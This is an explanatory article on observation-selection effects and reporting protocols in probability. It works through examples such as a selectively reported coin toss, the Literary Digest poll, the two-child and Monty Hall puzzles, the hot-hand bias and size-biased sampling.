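# Observation-selection effects: how being told, picked or alive changes what one should believe about a chance event

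## How can a credence rightly differ from a known chance?

Observation-selection effects arise when some outcomes of a chance process are more likely than others to come to a person's notice, or to leave anyone alive to notice them. A person who reasons from what she observes has to allow for this. The subject lies between probability theory and the philosophy of evidence, and has applications in cosmology, evolutionary biology and statistics. Francis Bacon described a simple effect of a related kind in 1620, but systematic study is recent. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *A Primer on the Anthropic Principle*, dates the modern era to a series of papers by the cosmologist Brandon Carter, who coined the term "anthropic principle" in 1974. Carter came to regret the name because the reasoning applies to any observers, including non-human ones.

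### A toss you hear about

A single coin toss can show the basic mechanism. A friend tosses a fair coin where you cannot see it. She always tells you that she made a toss if it lands heads, but only one time in four if it lands tails. You know her habit, and she never says how the coin landed. Today she mentions a toss. How confident should you be that it landed heads?

Out of 1,000 such tosses, about 500 land heads, and you hear about all of them. The other 500 land tails, and you hear about 125 of them. So you hear about 625 tosses, of which 500, or four in five, are heads. The 375 tosses your friend doesn't mention are all tails.

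Bayes' rule gives the same answer without the counting. The conditional probability of A given B is the probability that both hold, divided by the probability that B holds. The probability that the coin lands heads and your friend mentions it is 1/2 × 1 = 1/2. The probability that she mentions the toss at all is 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/4 = 5/8. The probability of heads, given that she mentions the toss, is therefore 1/2 divided by 5/8, or 4/5.

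The probability of A given B can be very different from the probability of B given A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) illustrates this with American deaths in 2000. About 57% of the people who died were 75 or older, but only about 8% of people that age died. With the coin, the probability that you hear of the toss given heads is 1, but the probability of heads given that you hear of the toss is 4/5.

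Your credence in heads should be 4/5, because you have learned that you heard about the toss, and hearing about it is four times as probable on heads as on tails. The toss itself is equally probable on heads and on tails, so learning only that it happened would leave you at 1/2. Bradley (2012), in *Four Problems about Self-Locating Belief*, traces the mistake of answering 1/2 in cases like this to the assumption that if a piece of evidence is true, one learns it. The assumption is harmless when a die rolls across the table in front of you, but it fails here because your friend can toss the coin without your ever knowing.

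### Chance, credence and the odds formula

Chance is the objective probability that a process will produce an outcome, here 1/2. Credence is how confident a person is in a claim, given what she knows, on a scale from 0 to 1, and yours is now 4/5.

The usual rule for changing credences is conditionalization. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* sets it out, one drops to zero every possibility that the new evidence excludes and scales up the rest by a common factor until they sum to 1. Before your friend spoke there were three live possibilities:

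- heads, and she mentions it: 1/2
- tails, and she mentions it: 1/8
- tails, and she keeps quiet: 3/8

Hearing of the toss rules out the last of these. Multiplying the remaining probabilities by 8/5 gives 4/5 for heads and 1/5 for tails. This doesn't change the ratio of heads to tails, which was already 4 to 1 among the tosses she mentions.

This is why odds are the handiest unit for the subject. The odds on an outcome are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a probability of 4/5 is odds of 4 to 1, or simply 4. In these terms the general formula is:

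**odds on the outcome, once it is observed = chance odds × (probability of its being observed if it happened ÷ probability of an observation if it did not)**

"Observed" here means only that the event gets into your data, whether or not you see the result. The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much better one hypothesis predicts the evidence than its rival. By Bayes' rule, the probability of heads given the observation is the chance of heads times the probability of the observation given heads, divided by the overall probability of the observation. Dividing this by the matching expression for tails cancels the overall probability and gives the formula. For the coin, the chance odds are 1 and the likelihood ratio is 1 ÷ (1/4) = 4.

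The same reasoning applies when the chance is not 1/2. Suppose your friend rolls a die, always mentions the roll if it is a six, and mentions it one time in ten otherwise. The chance odds on a six are 1 to 5. Hearing only that the die was rolled multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio of 10, giving 10 to 5, so your credence in a six should be 2/3. Over 600 rolls, you would expect to hear of 100 sixes and 50 other results.

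Only the ratio matters, not how often she speaks. A friend who mentions one head in a hundred and one tail in four hundred gives you the same 4/5. If she mentions the same fraction of heads as of tails, the ratio is 1 and your credence stays at the chance.

### What the news leaves alone

Your friend's remark didn't affect the coin. The chance of heads on that toss was 1/2, and it would be a mistake to conclude that the coin must have favoured heads. Chances do change with time, though. The philosopher David Lewis, in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance*, gives the example of someone who enters a labyrinth at 11:00 and tosses a coin at every branch. Her chance of reaching the centre by noon might be 42% at the start, 26% after half an hour of bad luck, 78% at 11:45, and 100% once she gets there. Likewise, once a coin has landed, the chance that it landed heads is 1 or 0, so "the chance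 of the toss" here means the chance just before the toss.

The next toss also has a 1/2 chance of heads, and your credence in heads should be 1/2, since your friend's habit has not yet filtered it. But for the next toss *that she mentions*, your credence in heads should be 4/5, even before she makes it.

She saw the coin, so her own credence in heads is approximately 1 or 0. If it landed tails, she is certain of tails while your credence in heads is 4/5. Neither of you has reasoned badly, because you have different evidence. Her habit also doesn't raise your credence in heads on average. If you know that she is about to make a toss, there is a 5/8 probability that your credence will rise to 4/5 and a 3/8 probability that it will fall to 0 because she stays silent. The average is 5/8 × 4/5 = 1/2, the credence you started with.

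Lewis's Principal Principle is that if you know the chance of an outcome, your credence in it should equal that chance, unless you have inadmissible evidence. Evidence is inadmissible if it bears on the outcome other than through its chance, as seeing how the coin landed does. A record of 86 heads in 100 earlier tosses is admissible. It can change your opinion about the chance, but if you are still sure that the chance is 1/2, it should not change your credence in heads on the next toss.

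Lewis counts a reliable witness's report after the toss as inadmissible evidence, including a report that nine of ten tosses landed heads and that yours was among the ten. Your friend's remark similarly places the toss in a group of which four-fifths landed heads, without giving you any reason to revise the chance. You still use the known chance as your starting odds. Philosophers disagree about exactly which evidence counts as inadmissible.

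### Nets and polls

Your friend's habit produces a selection effect, a link between what a thing is like and whether it gets into one's data. The astronomer Arthur Eddington gave the standard illustration, a fishing net, in *The Philosophy of Physical Science*, his Cambridge lectures of 1938. He imagined a student of fish who surveys his catch and concludes that all sea creatures are at least two inches long and have gills. One onlooker objects that the net cannot catch anything shorter than that. Another, more tactful, suggests that the man could have reached his conclusion about size more easily by examining the net.

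Eddington thought that some laws of nature reflect the equipment physicists observe with, much as the two-inch rule reflects the mesh. Later writers, including Bostrom and Bradley, use the net to make a point about evidence, which the odds formula explains. Suppose that a tenth of the fish in the water are under two inches. If the net took fish at random, the probability that a catch of a hundred would contain no small fish is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. Such a catch would be very strong evidence against there being that many small fish. With the coarse net, however, a catch without small fish is certain whether or not the water holds any, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the catch provides no evidence either way. The observation about gills is still evidence, provided that having gills doesn't affect whether a fish is caught.

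So a selection effect can take away evidence that one seemed to have, as with the net, or supply evidence that one might have overlooked, as with the coin.

The best-known real case is the opinion poll that the *Literary Digest*, a weekly magazine, ran before the 1936 American presidential election. The magazine posted about 10 million ballot cards, mostly to addresses from telephone directories and car registers. In the poll's final returns, which History Matters reproduces, the Republican, Alf Landon, received 1,293,669 votes and President Franklin Roosevelt received 972,897. Roosevelt won the election with 61% of the vote.

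Lusinchi (2012) argues in *"President" Landon and the 1936 Literary Digest Poll* that the poll was distorted more by who replied than by who was on the magazine's list. He reanalysed a Gallup survey of May 1937 that had asked people how they voted, whether they had received a *Digest* ballot and whether they had sent it back. He estimates that about 31% of the Landon supporters on the list returned their ballots, compared with only about 18% of the Roosevelt supporters. Most people on the list had supported Roosevelt, as had about 54% of telephone and car owners, which contradicts the textbook explanation that these owners were well off and voted Republican.

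There were thus two filters, one after the other, and their likelihood ratios multiply. The table counts only votes for the two main candidates.

| Group | Roosevelt's share | Odds on Roosevelt | Likelihood ratio of the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| All voters | 62.5% | 1.67 | – |
| People on the *Digest*'s list | 56.6% | 1.30 | 0.78 (getting onto the list) |
| People who sent the card back | 42.9% | 0.75 | 0.58 (replying) |

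Someone who drew one returned card at random should have had a credence of about 43% that it was for Roosevelt, even if she knew that 62.5% of voters preferred him. The mistake was to read the 43% as a figure for the electorate.

The middle row is the least secure because it rests on the memories of 764 people half a year after the event, in a survey that was not a random sample. Lusinchi also had no direct way to correct the figures for people who had not replied, so he used the correction that fitted those who had. In an earlier and rougher calculation, the political scientist Peverill Squire attributed about 11 points of the error to the list and about 7 to the missing replies, whereas Lusinchi attributed about 6 and 14. Both concluded that Roosevelt would have come out ahead if everyone had replied, so the textbook story is incomplete by either calculation.

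### Hearing of a toss, being drawn, and existing

In all these examples the filter is a friend, a net or a postal survey. Bostrom reserves the term "observation selection effect" for a more basic filter, "the precondition that somebody be there to 'have' the data". There has to be an observer in a suitable place before the limits of any instrument can matter. Bostrom imagines a telepathic survey that asks every intelligent species in the cosmos whether intelligent life evolved on its planet. All of them answer yes. Their agreement is no evidence that intelligence evolves easily, because the planets where it failed to evolve have nobody to answer.

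Observation-selection effects are not always easy to tell from ordinary selection effects. Bacon described a temple that displayed a picture of people who had made vows to the gods and then escaped shipwreck. A sceptic asked where he could see the people who had made their vows and drowned. Bostrom classes this as an ordinary selection effect, even though the drowned cannot report, because people ashore could have noticed that the sailors were missing. Some writers use "observation-selection effect" for selection effects of every kind.

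It helps to ask what would have happened to you if the coin had landed the other way. With the friend's coin, you would have been sitting in the same place, but you might have heard nothing. The probabilities in the formula come from her habit, and anyone who knows it can check them.

The situation is different when the outcome affects how many people a draw picks, or how large a group is, and you find yourself among those picked or in the group. Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2026), in *Probabilistic inference in very large universes*, repeat an example from the cosmologists Jaume Garriga and Alexander Vilenkin. A universe holds equal numbers of large and small civilizations, each with exactly one astronomer, and nobody can find out how many people live in her own. An astronomer should give probability 1/2 to living in a large civilization, because half of all astronomers do. An ordinary citizen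 should give a higher probability, because most ordinary citizens live in large civilizations. If the large civilizations have ten times as many citizens, her odds of living in one are 10 to 1. Both the astronomer and the citizen are right, even though they may agree on every fact about the universe as a whole. Azhar and colleagues call probabilities for the state of the universe "third-person" and probabilities for what a particular observer will find "first-person".

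In that universe both kinds of civilization exist, so their proportions can be counted. Suppose instead that a coin toss determines whether a certain person will ever exist. If it lands the wrong way, there is no one in her position, and so no one to observe that she was passed over. The odds formula still requires the probability of her observation on each outcome, and philosophers disagree about what values to use. Bradley traces part of the difficulty to the idea of a selection procedure. When someone draws a sample from a population, the procedure is a physical process with its own chances. When the question is who or where one is, the procedure is only a metaphor, and the probabilities it yields are only those that a reasonable person would assign.

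## How does the way a result reaches you change its probability?

The friend with the coin could only mention a toss or keep quiet. Most informants can choose among several true sentences. How much you learn from the sentence they pick depends on the reporting rule, the procedure that determines what you hear in each possible case. Some writers call it a protocol. Two people who hear the same true sentence and agree about all the chances can rightly end up with different credences if the sentence reached them under different rules.

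### Two children

The standard example appeared in Martin Gardner's *Scientific American* column in October 1959. Mr Smith has two children, and at least one of them is a boy. What is the probability that both are boys? If boys and girls are equally common and the sex of one child doesn't affect the sex of the other, the textbook answer is 1/3. In *Variations on the two-child problem*, Börgers and Nour Eddine (2023) point out that this answer assumes a particular way of finding out about the boy.

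Among 400 families with two children, about 100 have two boys, 100 have two girls and 200 have one of each. If all 400 were at a school meeting and the principal asked every family with a boy to go to another room, about 300 would go, and 100 of those would have two boys. So if Mr Smith, who has two children, gets up when the principal asks, the probability that he has two boys is 1/3.

Now suppose you run into Mr Smith on a walk with one of his children, picked by him at random, and the child is a boy. If all 400 fathers took such a walk, all 100 with two boys would bring a boy, but only 100 of the 200 with one of each would. Half of the fathers you could meet with a boy therefore have two boys, so your credence that Mr Smith has two boys should be 1/2.

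A formula covers both cases. Let *q* be the probability that a family with one boy and one girl gives you news of a boy. A family with two boys always does. The probability of two boys, given the news, is then

**(1/4) ÷ (1/4 + *q*/2) = 1/(1 + 2*q*)**

At the school meeting *q* is 1, and on the random walk it is 1/2. The value on a walk depends on how Mr Smith chooses which child to take, not on your meeting him by accident. If he never takes a daughter, *q* is 1 and the probability of two boys is 1/3 again. If he takes a son only when he has no daughter, *q* is 0, and seeing him with a son makes two boys certain.

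Extra detail can also change the probability. Suppose you ask an all-knowing source whether Mr Smith has a son called Adam, and the answer is yes. A family with two boys is almost twice as likely to include an Adam as a family with one boy and one girl, because either boy could have the name. This nearly offsets the fact that two-boy families are half as common. If one boy in 50 is called Adam, the probability that Mr Smith has two boys is 0.4975.

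Börgers and Nour Eddine also imagine a government that orders every family with a boy to send one to register for the draft. Parents of two boys toss a coin to decide which. Mr Smith arrives with a boy who gives his name as Adam. Because each family sends only one boy, a two-boy family is no more likely than a one-boy family to send an Adam. The name is therefore almost no evidence here, and the probability that Mr Smith has two boys is back to about 1/3.

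Bar-Hillel and Falk (1982), in *Some teasers concerning conditional probabilities*, concluded that a probability model for puzzles of this kind has to represent the procedure that produced the information as well as the information itself.

### Monty Hall and the careless host

In the Monty Hall puzzle, which the columnist Marilyn vos Savant made famous in 1990, a car is equally likely to be behind any of three doors, and goats are behind the other two. You choose door 1. The host, who knows where the car is, opens door 3 and shows you a goat. He always opens a door you didn't choose that has a goat behind it, and if there are two such doors, he picks between them at random. Should you switch to door 2?

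In 600 games in which you choose door 1, the car is behind each door about 200 times. When it is behind door 1, the host opens door 3 in about 100 games. When it is behind door 2, he has to open door 3, and does so in all 200 or so. When it is behind door 3, he never opens that door. He therefore opens door 3 in about 300 games, and the car is behind door 2 in about 200 of them, so switching wins with probability 2/3.

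A host who opens door 2 or door 3 at random, regardless of what is behind it, also opens door 3 in about 300 games, but the car is behind each of the three doors in 100 of them. In the 100 games with the car behind door 3, he reveals it. The other 200 divide evenly between door 1 and door 2, so if you see a goat, switching wins with probability 1/2. In *Monty Hall, Monty Fall, Monty Crawl*, Rosenthal (2008) describes a host who slips on a banana peel and falls against the door, and the probability is again 1/2.

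The table gives the probabilities for several hosts. In every row you have chosen door 1 and seen a goat behind door 3.

| Host's rule | Probability of this sight if the car is behind door 1 | Probability of this sight if the car is behind door 2 | Credence that the car is behind door 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids the car, picks at random if he has a choice | 1/2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Avoids the car, picks door 2 if he has a choice | 0 | 1 | 1 |
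| Avoids the car, picks door 3 if he has a choice | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Opens door 2 or 3 at random | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Opens a door only if you have chosen the car | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |

Rosenthal calls a common argument for the answer of 2/3 "shaky". The argument is that your door had a probability of 1/3 at the start and the host was bound to show you a goat, so the probability is still 1/3. But the host in the second row was also bound to show you a goat, and when he opens door 3, the probability that the car is behind your door falls to 0.

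If a host who avoids the car opens door 3 with probability *p* when he has a choice, switching after he opens door 3 wins with probability 1/(1 + *p*). This lies between 1/2 and 1, so switching never lowers your chances. Whatever the host's preference, someone who always switches wins two games in three in the long run, because she wins whenever her first choice was wrong.

### Conditioning on the message

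The statistician Glenn Shafer has argued since 1985 that puzzles like these come from conditioning on the wrong event. In *Response to the Discussion of Belief Functions*, he uses the case of three prisoners, Art, Bob and Carl. One will die and two will go free, and Art gives each a 1/3 probability of dying. The guard knows who will die but may not tell Art his own fate. Art persuades him to name one prisoner who will go free, and the guard names Carl.

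If Art crosses Carl off and rescales the remaining probabilities, his probability of dying rises from 1/3 to 1/2. It would also have risen to 1/2 if the guard had named Bob. This reasoning is wrong, because if Art knew that either answer would raise his probability to 1/2, he could have raised it without asking.

Shafer proposes that Art condition on the event that *the guard says* Carl will go free. If Bob will die, the guard has to name Carl. If Art will die, the guard can name either Bob or Carl, and Art might suppose that he would name Carl half the time. The odds that Art rather than Bob will die are then 1/2 to 1, so Art's probability of dying is still 1/3. If the guard instead names Carl whenever he can, hearing "Carl" raises that probability to 1/2, while hearing "Bob" would show that Art is safe.

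Shafer warns that someone who conditions on bare facts, without considering how those facts reached them, is open to paradox and "perhaps even to manipulation by those supplying the information". For example, the guard can frighten Art by telling him only true things.

Neufeld and Finnestad recount, in *One game show, two boys, two aces, three prisoners*, the card puzzle Shafer used to make his original case for protocols. A pack has four cards, the aces of spades and hearts and the twos of clubs and diamonds, and you deal two of them to a friend. There are six possible hands. She tells you that she has an ace, which leaves five hands, one of them with both aces. Then she adds that she has the ace of spades. Only three hands contain it, so the probability that she has both aces seems to rise from 1/5 to 1/3. But it would seem to rise in the same way if she had said hearts, and if she has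 an ace, it must be one or the other.

The answer again depends on the rule. If you had asked her specifically about the ace of spades, 1/3 is right. If she was going to name one of her aces, choosing at random if she had two, she would say "spades" only half of the time when she had both. That hand gets half the weight of each of the other two, so the probability is 1/2 ÷ 5/2, or 1/5, as a contributor to *Drawing Two Aces*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, works out. In that case, learning the suit doesn't change the probability that her other card is an ace.

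*On the History and Limitations of Probability Updating* (Shafer, 2021) describes a protocol as a branching tree in which each point is a state of knowledge that a person can actually reach. If you watch ten coin tosses in order, the tree has 1,023 such points before the last coin lands. But one can define 2 to the power of 1,024 events on ten tosses, and almost none of them is ever exactly what you have learned. For example, you never learn only that at least one of the first two tosses landed heads, because if you watched them, you also know which one did. Similarly, someone who meets Mr Smith's children one at a time never learns only that he has at least one boy, which would take something like the principal's question.

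### When the shortcut is safe

Grünwald and Halpern, in *Updating Probabilities*, give this argument a formal version. Their naive space contains only the ways the world might be. For the prisoners there are three, one for each man who might die. Their sophisticated space contains pairs, each made up of a way the world might be and a message that one might receive in it. For the prisoners there are four:

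- Art dies and the guard names Bob
- Art dies and the guard names Carl
- Bob dies and the guard names Carl
- Carl dies and the guard names Bob

Conditioning in the sophisticated space gives the right answer if one has the probabilities it requires. Naive conditioning is a shortcut that keeps every possibility consistent with the message and rescales their probabilities, ignoring how the informant came to send that message.

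The shortcut works if the message was equally probable under every possibility it leaves open. Statisticians call this condition *coarsening at random*, because a message such as "Carl will go free" describes the truth only coarsely. The likelihood ratio between any two remaining possibilities is then 1, so their relative odds stay the same. If the condition fails, the shortcut gives the wrong probability for at least one possibility.

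Grünwald and Halpern show that the condition "applies rather rarely". It is certain to hold, whatever the probabilities, only if exactly one of the possible messages is true in any given case. The school meeting satisfies this requirement because each family either goes to the other room or stays, and has no choice about which. The naive answer of 1/3 was therefore correct.

If there are two possible messages and they overlap, coarsening at random cannot hold for both unless the overlap is either certain or impossible. When only the first message is true, the informant must send it, so he sends it with probability 1. Coarsening at random then requires him to send it with probability 1 when both messages are true as well. He therefore never sends the second message when both are true, but he does send it when it alone is true, so the condition fails for the second message. The prisoners and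 the standard Monty Hall game are both of this type. So is the random walk with Mr Smith, since a family with one of each could have shown you a boy or a girl.

With three possible messages, the condition holds in only a few special arrangements. In one of them, exactly two messages are true in every case, and the informant sends each true message half of the time. A guard who named one of the two lucky prisoners at random, even if that meant naming Art, would fit this description. If that guard said "Carl", Art's probability of dying really would rise to 1/2, because the guard might have said "Art" if Art were one of the lucky two.

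For larger sets of messages, Grünwald and Halpern reduce the question to a set of linear equations, with one equation for each group of cases that the messages do not distinguish and one unknown for each message. The equations often outnumber the unknowns and have no acceptable solution. Grünwald and Halpern conclude that working in the naive space is in general "likely to give highly misleading answers".

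Statisticians nevertheless rely on coarsening at random every day, and Grünwald and Halpern explain why they can. The condition holds automatically if someone chooses which question to ask, or which sensor to read, without regard to the facts, and then passes on the true answer. A laboratory that loses some blood samples by accident also meets the condition, as long as the accidents have nothing to do with what was in the blood. The data alone can't show whether the condition holds, so one has to know something about how the messages came about. Richard Gill, Mark van der Laan and James Robins proved that any set of frequencies with which messages arrive is compatible with the condition, although sometimes only if one gives probability 0 to cases that had seemed possible.

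### A flip picked from a sequence

A researcher can also create a selection effect by the way she samples her own records, as Miller and Sanjurjo (2018), in *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?*, show with three flips of a fair coin. Mark every flip that comes immediately after a heads. The eight equally likely sequences are:

| Sequence | Marked flips | Share of heads among them |
|---|---|---|
| TTT | none | – |
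| TTH | none | – |
| THT | T | 0 |
| HTT | T | 0 |
| HTH | T | 0 |
| THH | H | 1 |
| HHT | H, T | 1/2 |
| HHH | H, H | 1 |

If you randomly choose one of the six sequences that have a marked flip, then randomly choose one of its marked flips, the probability that it landed heads is the average of the last column, (0 + 0 + 0 + 1 + 1/2 + 1) ÷ 6 = 5/12. If you instead pool the marked flips from all the sequences and draw one at random, the probability is 1/2, because four of the eight marked flips are heads.

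The two procedures weight the flips differently. In the pool, every marked flip has a 1/8 probability of being picked. If you choose a sequence first, the single marked flip in THT has a probability of 1/6, while each of the two in HHH has only 1/12. This lowers the probability of picking heads, because when a marked flip lands heads, the next flip, if there is one, is also marked, and the two split their sequence's probability.

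The whole effect comes from the second flip. Suppose the first flip was heads, so the second is marked. If the second lands tails, it is the only marked flip and you are certain to pick it. If it lands heads, the third flip is marked too, and you pick the second only half of the time. So if you learn that you picked the second flip, the odds on heads are 1/2 to 1, a probability of 1/3. No flip follows the third, so its result can't affect which flip you pick, and if you picked that one the probability of heads is 1/2. You pick the second and third flips equally often, so the overall probability of heads is the average of 1/3 and 1/2, which is 5/12.

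This is the Monty Hall calculation with coins in place of doors. The host had to open door 3 if the car was behind door 2, but could have opened door 2 instead if the car was behind door 1. Miller and Sanjurjo (2019), in *A Bridge from Monty Hall to the Hot Hand*, connect the two problems through what bridge players call the principle of restricted choice, under which an action is better evidence for a situation that forced it than for one that merely allowed it.

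As with the friend's coin, one should still assign heads a probability of 1/2 before each flip. There is also no bias if the researcher keeps flipping until she has a fixed number of marked flips, since the sequence then has no set length. But someone who overlooks the effect can lose money. Miller and Sanjurjo describe a ticket that costs $5 and depends on four flips of a fair coin. It pays $10 if more than half of the marked flips are heads and nothing if fewer than half are. A tie or a sequence without a marked flip leads to a new set of four. The ticket is worth only $4, even though the bet looks fair.

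The effect also matters in psychology. In 1985 Thomas Gilovich, Robert Vallone and Amos Tversky compared how often basketball players scored after a run of hits and after a run of misses. They found no reliable difference and called belief in the "hot hand" a cognitive illusion. But in a limited series of shots, a player with a constant chance of scoring is expected to score less often than that chance after a run of hits. For 100 shots at 50%, the expected proportion of hits after five hits in a row is only about 35%. Players who did equally well after hits and misses were therefore doing better after hits than a constant chance would predict. When Miller and Sanjurjo corrected for this, the original data showed significant streak shooting, with large effects. They acknowledge that fans may still believe in the hot hand too strongly.

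### When you don't know the rule

We can work out the sampling procedure in the coin and basketball examples, but often we can't. Art doesn't know how the guard chooses between two names, and a stranger who remarks that Mr Smith has a son doesn't explain why he brought it up.

A first step is to find the range of values the probability could take. For a Monty Hall host who always shows a goat, the probability that switching wins lies between 1/2 and 1, so you should switch whatever his preferences. The probability that both of Mr Smith's children are boys ranges from 1/3 to 1, which is too wide to be much use.

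You can narrow the range of answers by giving probabilities to the rules. Suppose you think it equally likely that the stranger asked Mr Smith whether he had a boy and that the stranger saw one of the children at random. If the family has one boy and one girl, the probability of hearing about a boy is 1 in the first case and 1/2 in the second. The average, *q*, is 3/4, so your credence in two boys should be 1/(1 + 3/2), or 0.4. This is slightly below the midpoint between 1/3 and 1/2 because asking turns up a boy more often than seeing a random child does, so the news is some evidence that the stranger asked.

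van Ommen, Koolen and colleagues (2015), in *Robust Probability Updating*, propose a method for people who don't want to guess. They treat the problem as a game in which the informant chooses his rule so as to make your prediction as bad as possible, and you choose the prediction that limits the damage. In their example someone rolls a fair die and tells you either that the result is in {1, 2, 3, 4} or that it is in {3, 4, 5, 6}. You hear the first. Naive conditioning gives each of the four numbers 1/4. But a 1 or a 2 would have forced this message, while a 3 or a 4 could have led to either. Under a scoring rule that penalises you by the logarithm of the probability you gave to the truth, the safest prediction is 1/3 each for 1 and 2, and 1/6 each for 3 and 4. An informant who tossed a coin when he had a choice would make those figures exactly right. For Monty Hall the method gives the familiar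 1/3 and 2/3.

Van Ommen and colleagues concede that real informants rarely try to make their audience as ignorant as possible. They defend the method because it guarantees a limit on your expected loss, whatever the rule turns out to be. A more serious difficulty is that in some games the recommended probabilities depend on how one scores the predictions. A credence shouldn't depend on the stakes, so the method yields a credence in the ordinary sense only in games where the scoring makes no difference to the probabilities. Van Ommen and colleagues prove that Monty Hall and a range of similar games meet this condition.

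All these methods assume that you can at least list the messages you might have received. Grünwald and Halpern discuss a case of Bas van Fraassen's in which a lost soldier, Judy Benjamin, radios her headquarters. Headquarters replies that it can't tell where she is, but that *if* she is in enemy territory, the odds are 3 to 1 that she is in one particular part of it. She would hardly have thought of this as a possible reply beforehand, let alone given it a probability.

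Bayesians usually reply to Shafer that one should condition on everything one has learned, including the fact that one learned it. Shafer answers that this already presupposes a protocol, and that once the demand for one is explicit, "it becomes obvious that the demand often cannot be satisfied". He thinks we need other methods to weigh unexpected evidence. In his earlier response, he allowed that conditioning can be persuasive even without a protocol if nothing suggests a systematic bias in what one hears. That seems the right standard for everyday use, but the guard's answer doesn't meet it, because he has orders never to give one of the possible answers.

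### Do people allow for selection?

Experiments suggest that many people don't consider how a result reached them when they judge its probability. In Donald Granberg and Thad Brown's 1995 study of the Monty Hall game, nearly all first-time players kept their original door, and most said that the two remaining doors were equally good. Participants who played 50 rounds learned to switch more often, but stopped improving after about 20 rounds, when they were switching roughly two-thirds of the time. Later studies have found a similar plateau. A player who switches at random in two-thirds of games wins about 56% of all games, compared with 67% for one who always switches.

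It isn't clear how much of this comes from ignoring the host's rule. Staying also spares a player the regret of having given up the car, and a player who thinks the doors are equally good has no reason to switch.

Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, designed a cleaner test at the University of Bonn. A computer drew six numbers at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants estimated their average. Each participant saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed her all the remaining numbers on the side she had guessed, and added some from the other side only if there were fewer than three. Participants knew this rule and had to pass a quiz on it before starting. In a control group, the screen also displayed a stand-in for each missing number, 70 for a low one and 130 for a high one, so both groups had the same information.

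In one task, a participant first saw 150 and then 110, 150 and 110, which average 130. The two missing numbers had to be below 100, where the average is 70, so the best estimate of the average of all six was (520 + 140) ÷ 6 = 110. The median answer was 110 in the control group and 120 among the 74 people who had to allow for the missing numbers themselves. On a scale where 0 is the correct estimate and 1 is the average of the visible numbers, those 74 people's answers over all eight tasks were 0.4 to 0.6 higher than the control group's.

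Most participants were best described as making either the full correction or none, rather than half of it. Enke looked for the rule that best fitted each participant's answers, and for 60% of people it was either exactly the correct rule or exactly the plain average of the visible numbers. Individual answers were noisy, and only 53% of participants followed any one rule in at least three tasks, but 87% of those followed one of these two.

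People seem to make this mistake mainly because they don't think of the missing numbers. A line on the screen reminding people about them cut the error by about half, whereas feedback on earlier rounds made no detectable difference. More complicated sets of numbers made the error worse even when the missing ones were just as easy to work out. Many people also averaged only the visible numbers when the computer had hidden the others at random. So part of what Enke measured is a habit of ignoring what one can't see, which leads to errors even when there is no selection to correct for.

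Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024), in *Everyday Econometricians*, found strong evidence of the same neglect in an investment game where people could learn from others' results. The bias was worse when the other investors were more sophisticated. Sophisticated investors turn down bad projects, so the results that others see make investing look safer than it is.

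## What does being picked, or being in a crowded room, say about the toss?

A person can learn about a coin toss from a report of it or from what happens to her because of it. For example, the host of a party might pick her out, or she might find herself in a crowd whose size depended on the toss.

### The greeting game

A host tosses a fair coin behind a screen. His 100 guests sit in separate booths and know the rules. If the coin lands heads, he picks one guest at random and greets her over a private intercom. If it lands tails, he picks two guests at random and greets each the same way. The host has just greeted you. How confident should you be that the coin landed heads?

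In 1,000 games, about 500 tosses land heads and lead to 500 greetings, and the other 500 land tails and lead to 1,000 greetings. Only 500 of the 1,500 greetings follow heads, so your credence in heads should be 1/3. The odds formula gives the same answer. The probability that he greets you is 1/100 if the coin lands heads and 2/100 if it lands tails, so the likelihood ratio is 1/2. Multiplying the chance odds of 1 by this ratio gives odds of 1/2, which is a credence of 1/3. The size of the crowd cancels out, so the answer would be the same with 10 guests or 10 million.

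A caterer in the kitchen who hears only that the host has greeted somebody should still give heads a probability of 1/2, because the host greets somebody in every game. So should the host until he looks at the coin. "He greeted somebody" and "he greeted me" are true in different games, though they can sound like the same news. The host greets somebody in all 1,000 games, and half of those are heads games. He greets you in only about 15, of which five are heads games and ten are tails games.

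In the other 985 games you hear nothing, and your credence in heads should rise very slightly, to 495/985, or 50.3%.

You can check the answer of 1/3 by betting, without counting any tails game twice. Suppose that whenever the host greets you, you can pay $1 for a ticket that is worth $3 if the coin landed heads. Over the 1,000 games you buy about 15 tickets and five win, so you break even. Each ticket comes from a different game, because the host never greets you more than once in a game. The caterer, who can buy one ticket in every game, would break even at $1.50 a ticket.

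### Size-biased sampling

When we sample the members of groups instead of the groups themselves, each group turns up in proportion to its size. Statisticians call this size-biased sampling. *Size bias, sampling, the waiting time paradox, and infinite divisibility* (Arratia and Goldstein, 2010) introduces it with a survey of 100 students who had lunch in a cafeteria. Each student says how many people sat at her table, including herself.

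| People at the table | Students who give this answer | Tables of this size | Share of students | Share of tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 20% | 40% |
| 2 | 30 | 15 | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 30 | 10 | 30% | 20% |
| 4 | 20 | 5 | 20% | 10% |

Only one table in ten seats four people, but one student in five eats at such a table. If you draw a table at random, every table has the same chance. If you draw a student, a table for four is four times as likely to come up as a table for one. So the probability of reaching a group of size *n* through one of its members is proportional to *n* times P(*n*), the share of groups that have that size. Dividing by the average group size, E[*n*], makes the probabilities add up to 1:

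**P\*(*n*) = *n*P(*n*) / E[*n*]**

The 50 tables seat 2 people on average, so the formula gives 4 × 0.1 ÷ 2 = 0.2 for a table of four, as in the survey.

In the greeting game, the group is the guests the host greets, either one or two with probability 1/2 each, so its average size is 1.5. For a guest in the group, the probability that it has only one member is (1 × 1/2) ÷ 1.5, or 1/3.

The formula gives a group of size zero probability 0. Arratia and Goldstein mention a survey that dials random numbers to find out how many telephone lines homes have. A home with three lines is three times as likely to get a call as a home with one, and a home with no lines can't get a call at all. Similarly, if the host greeted nobody on heads, any guest he greeted could be certain of tails.

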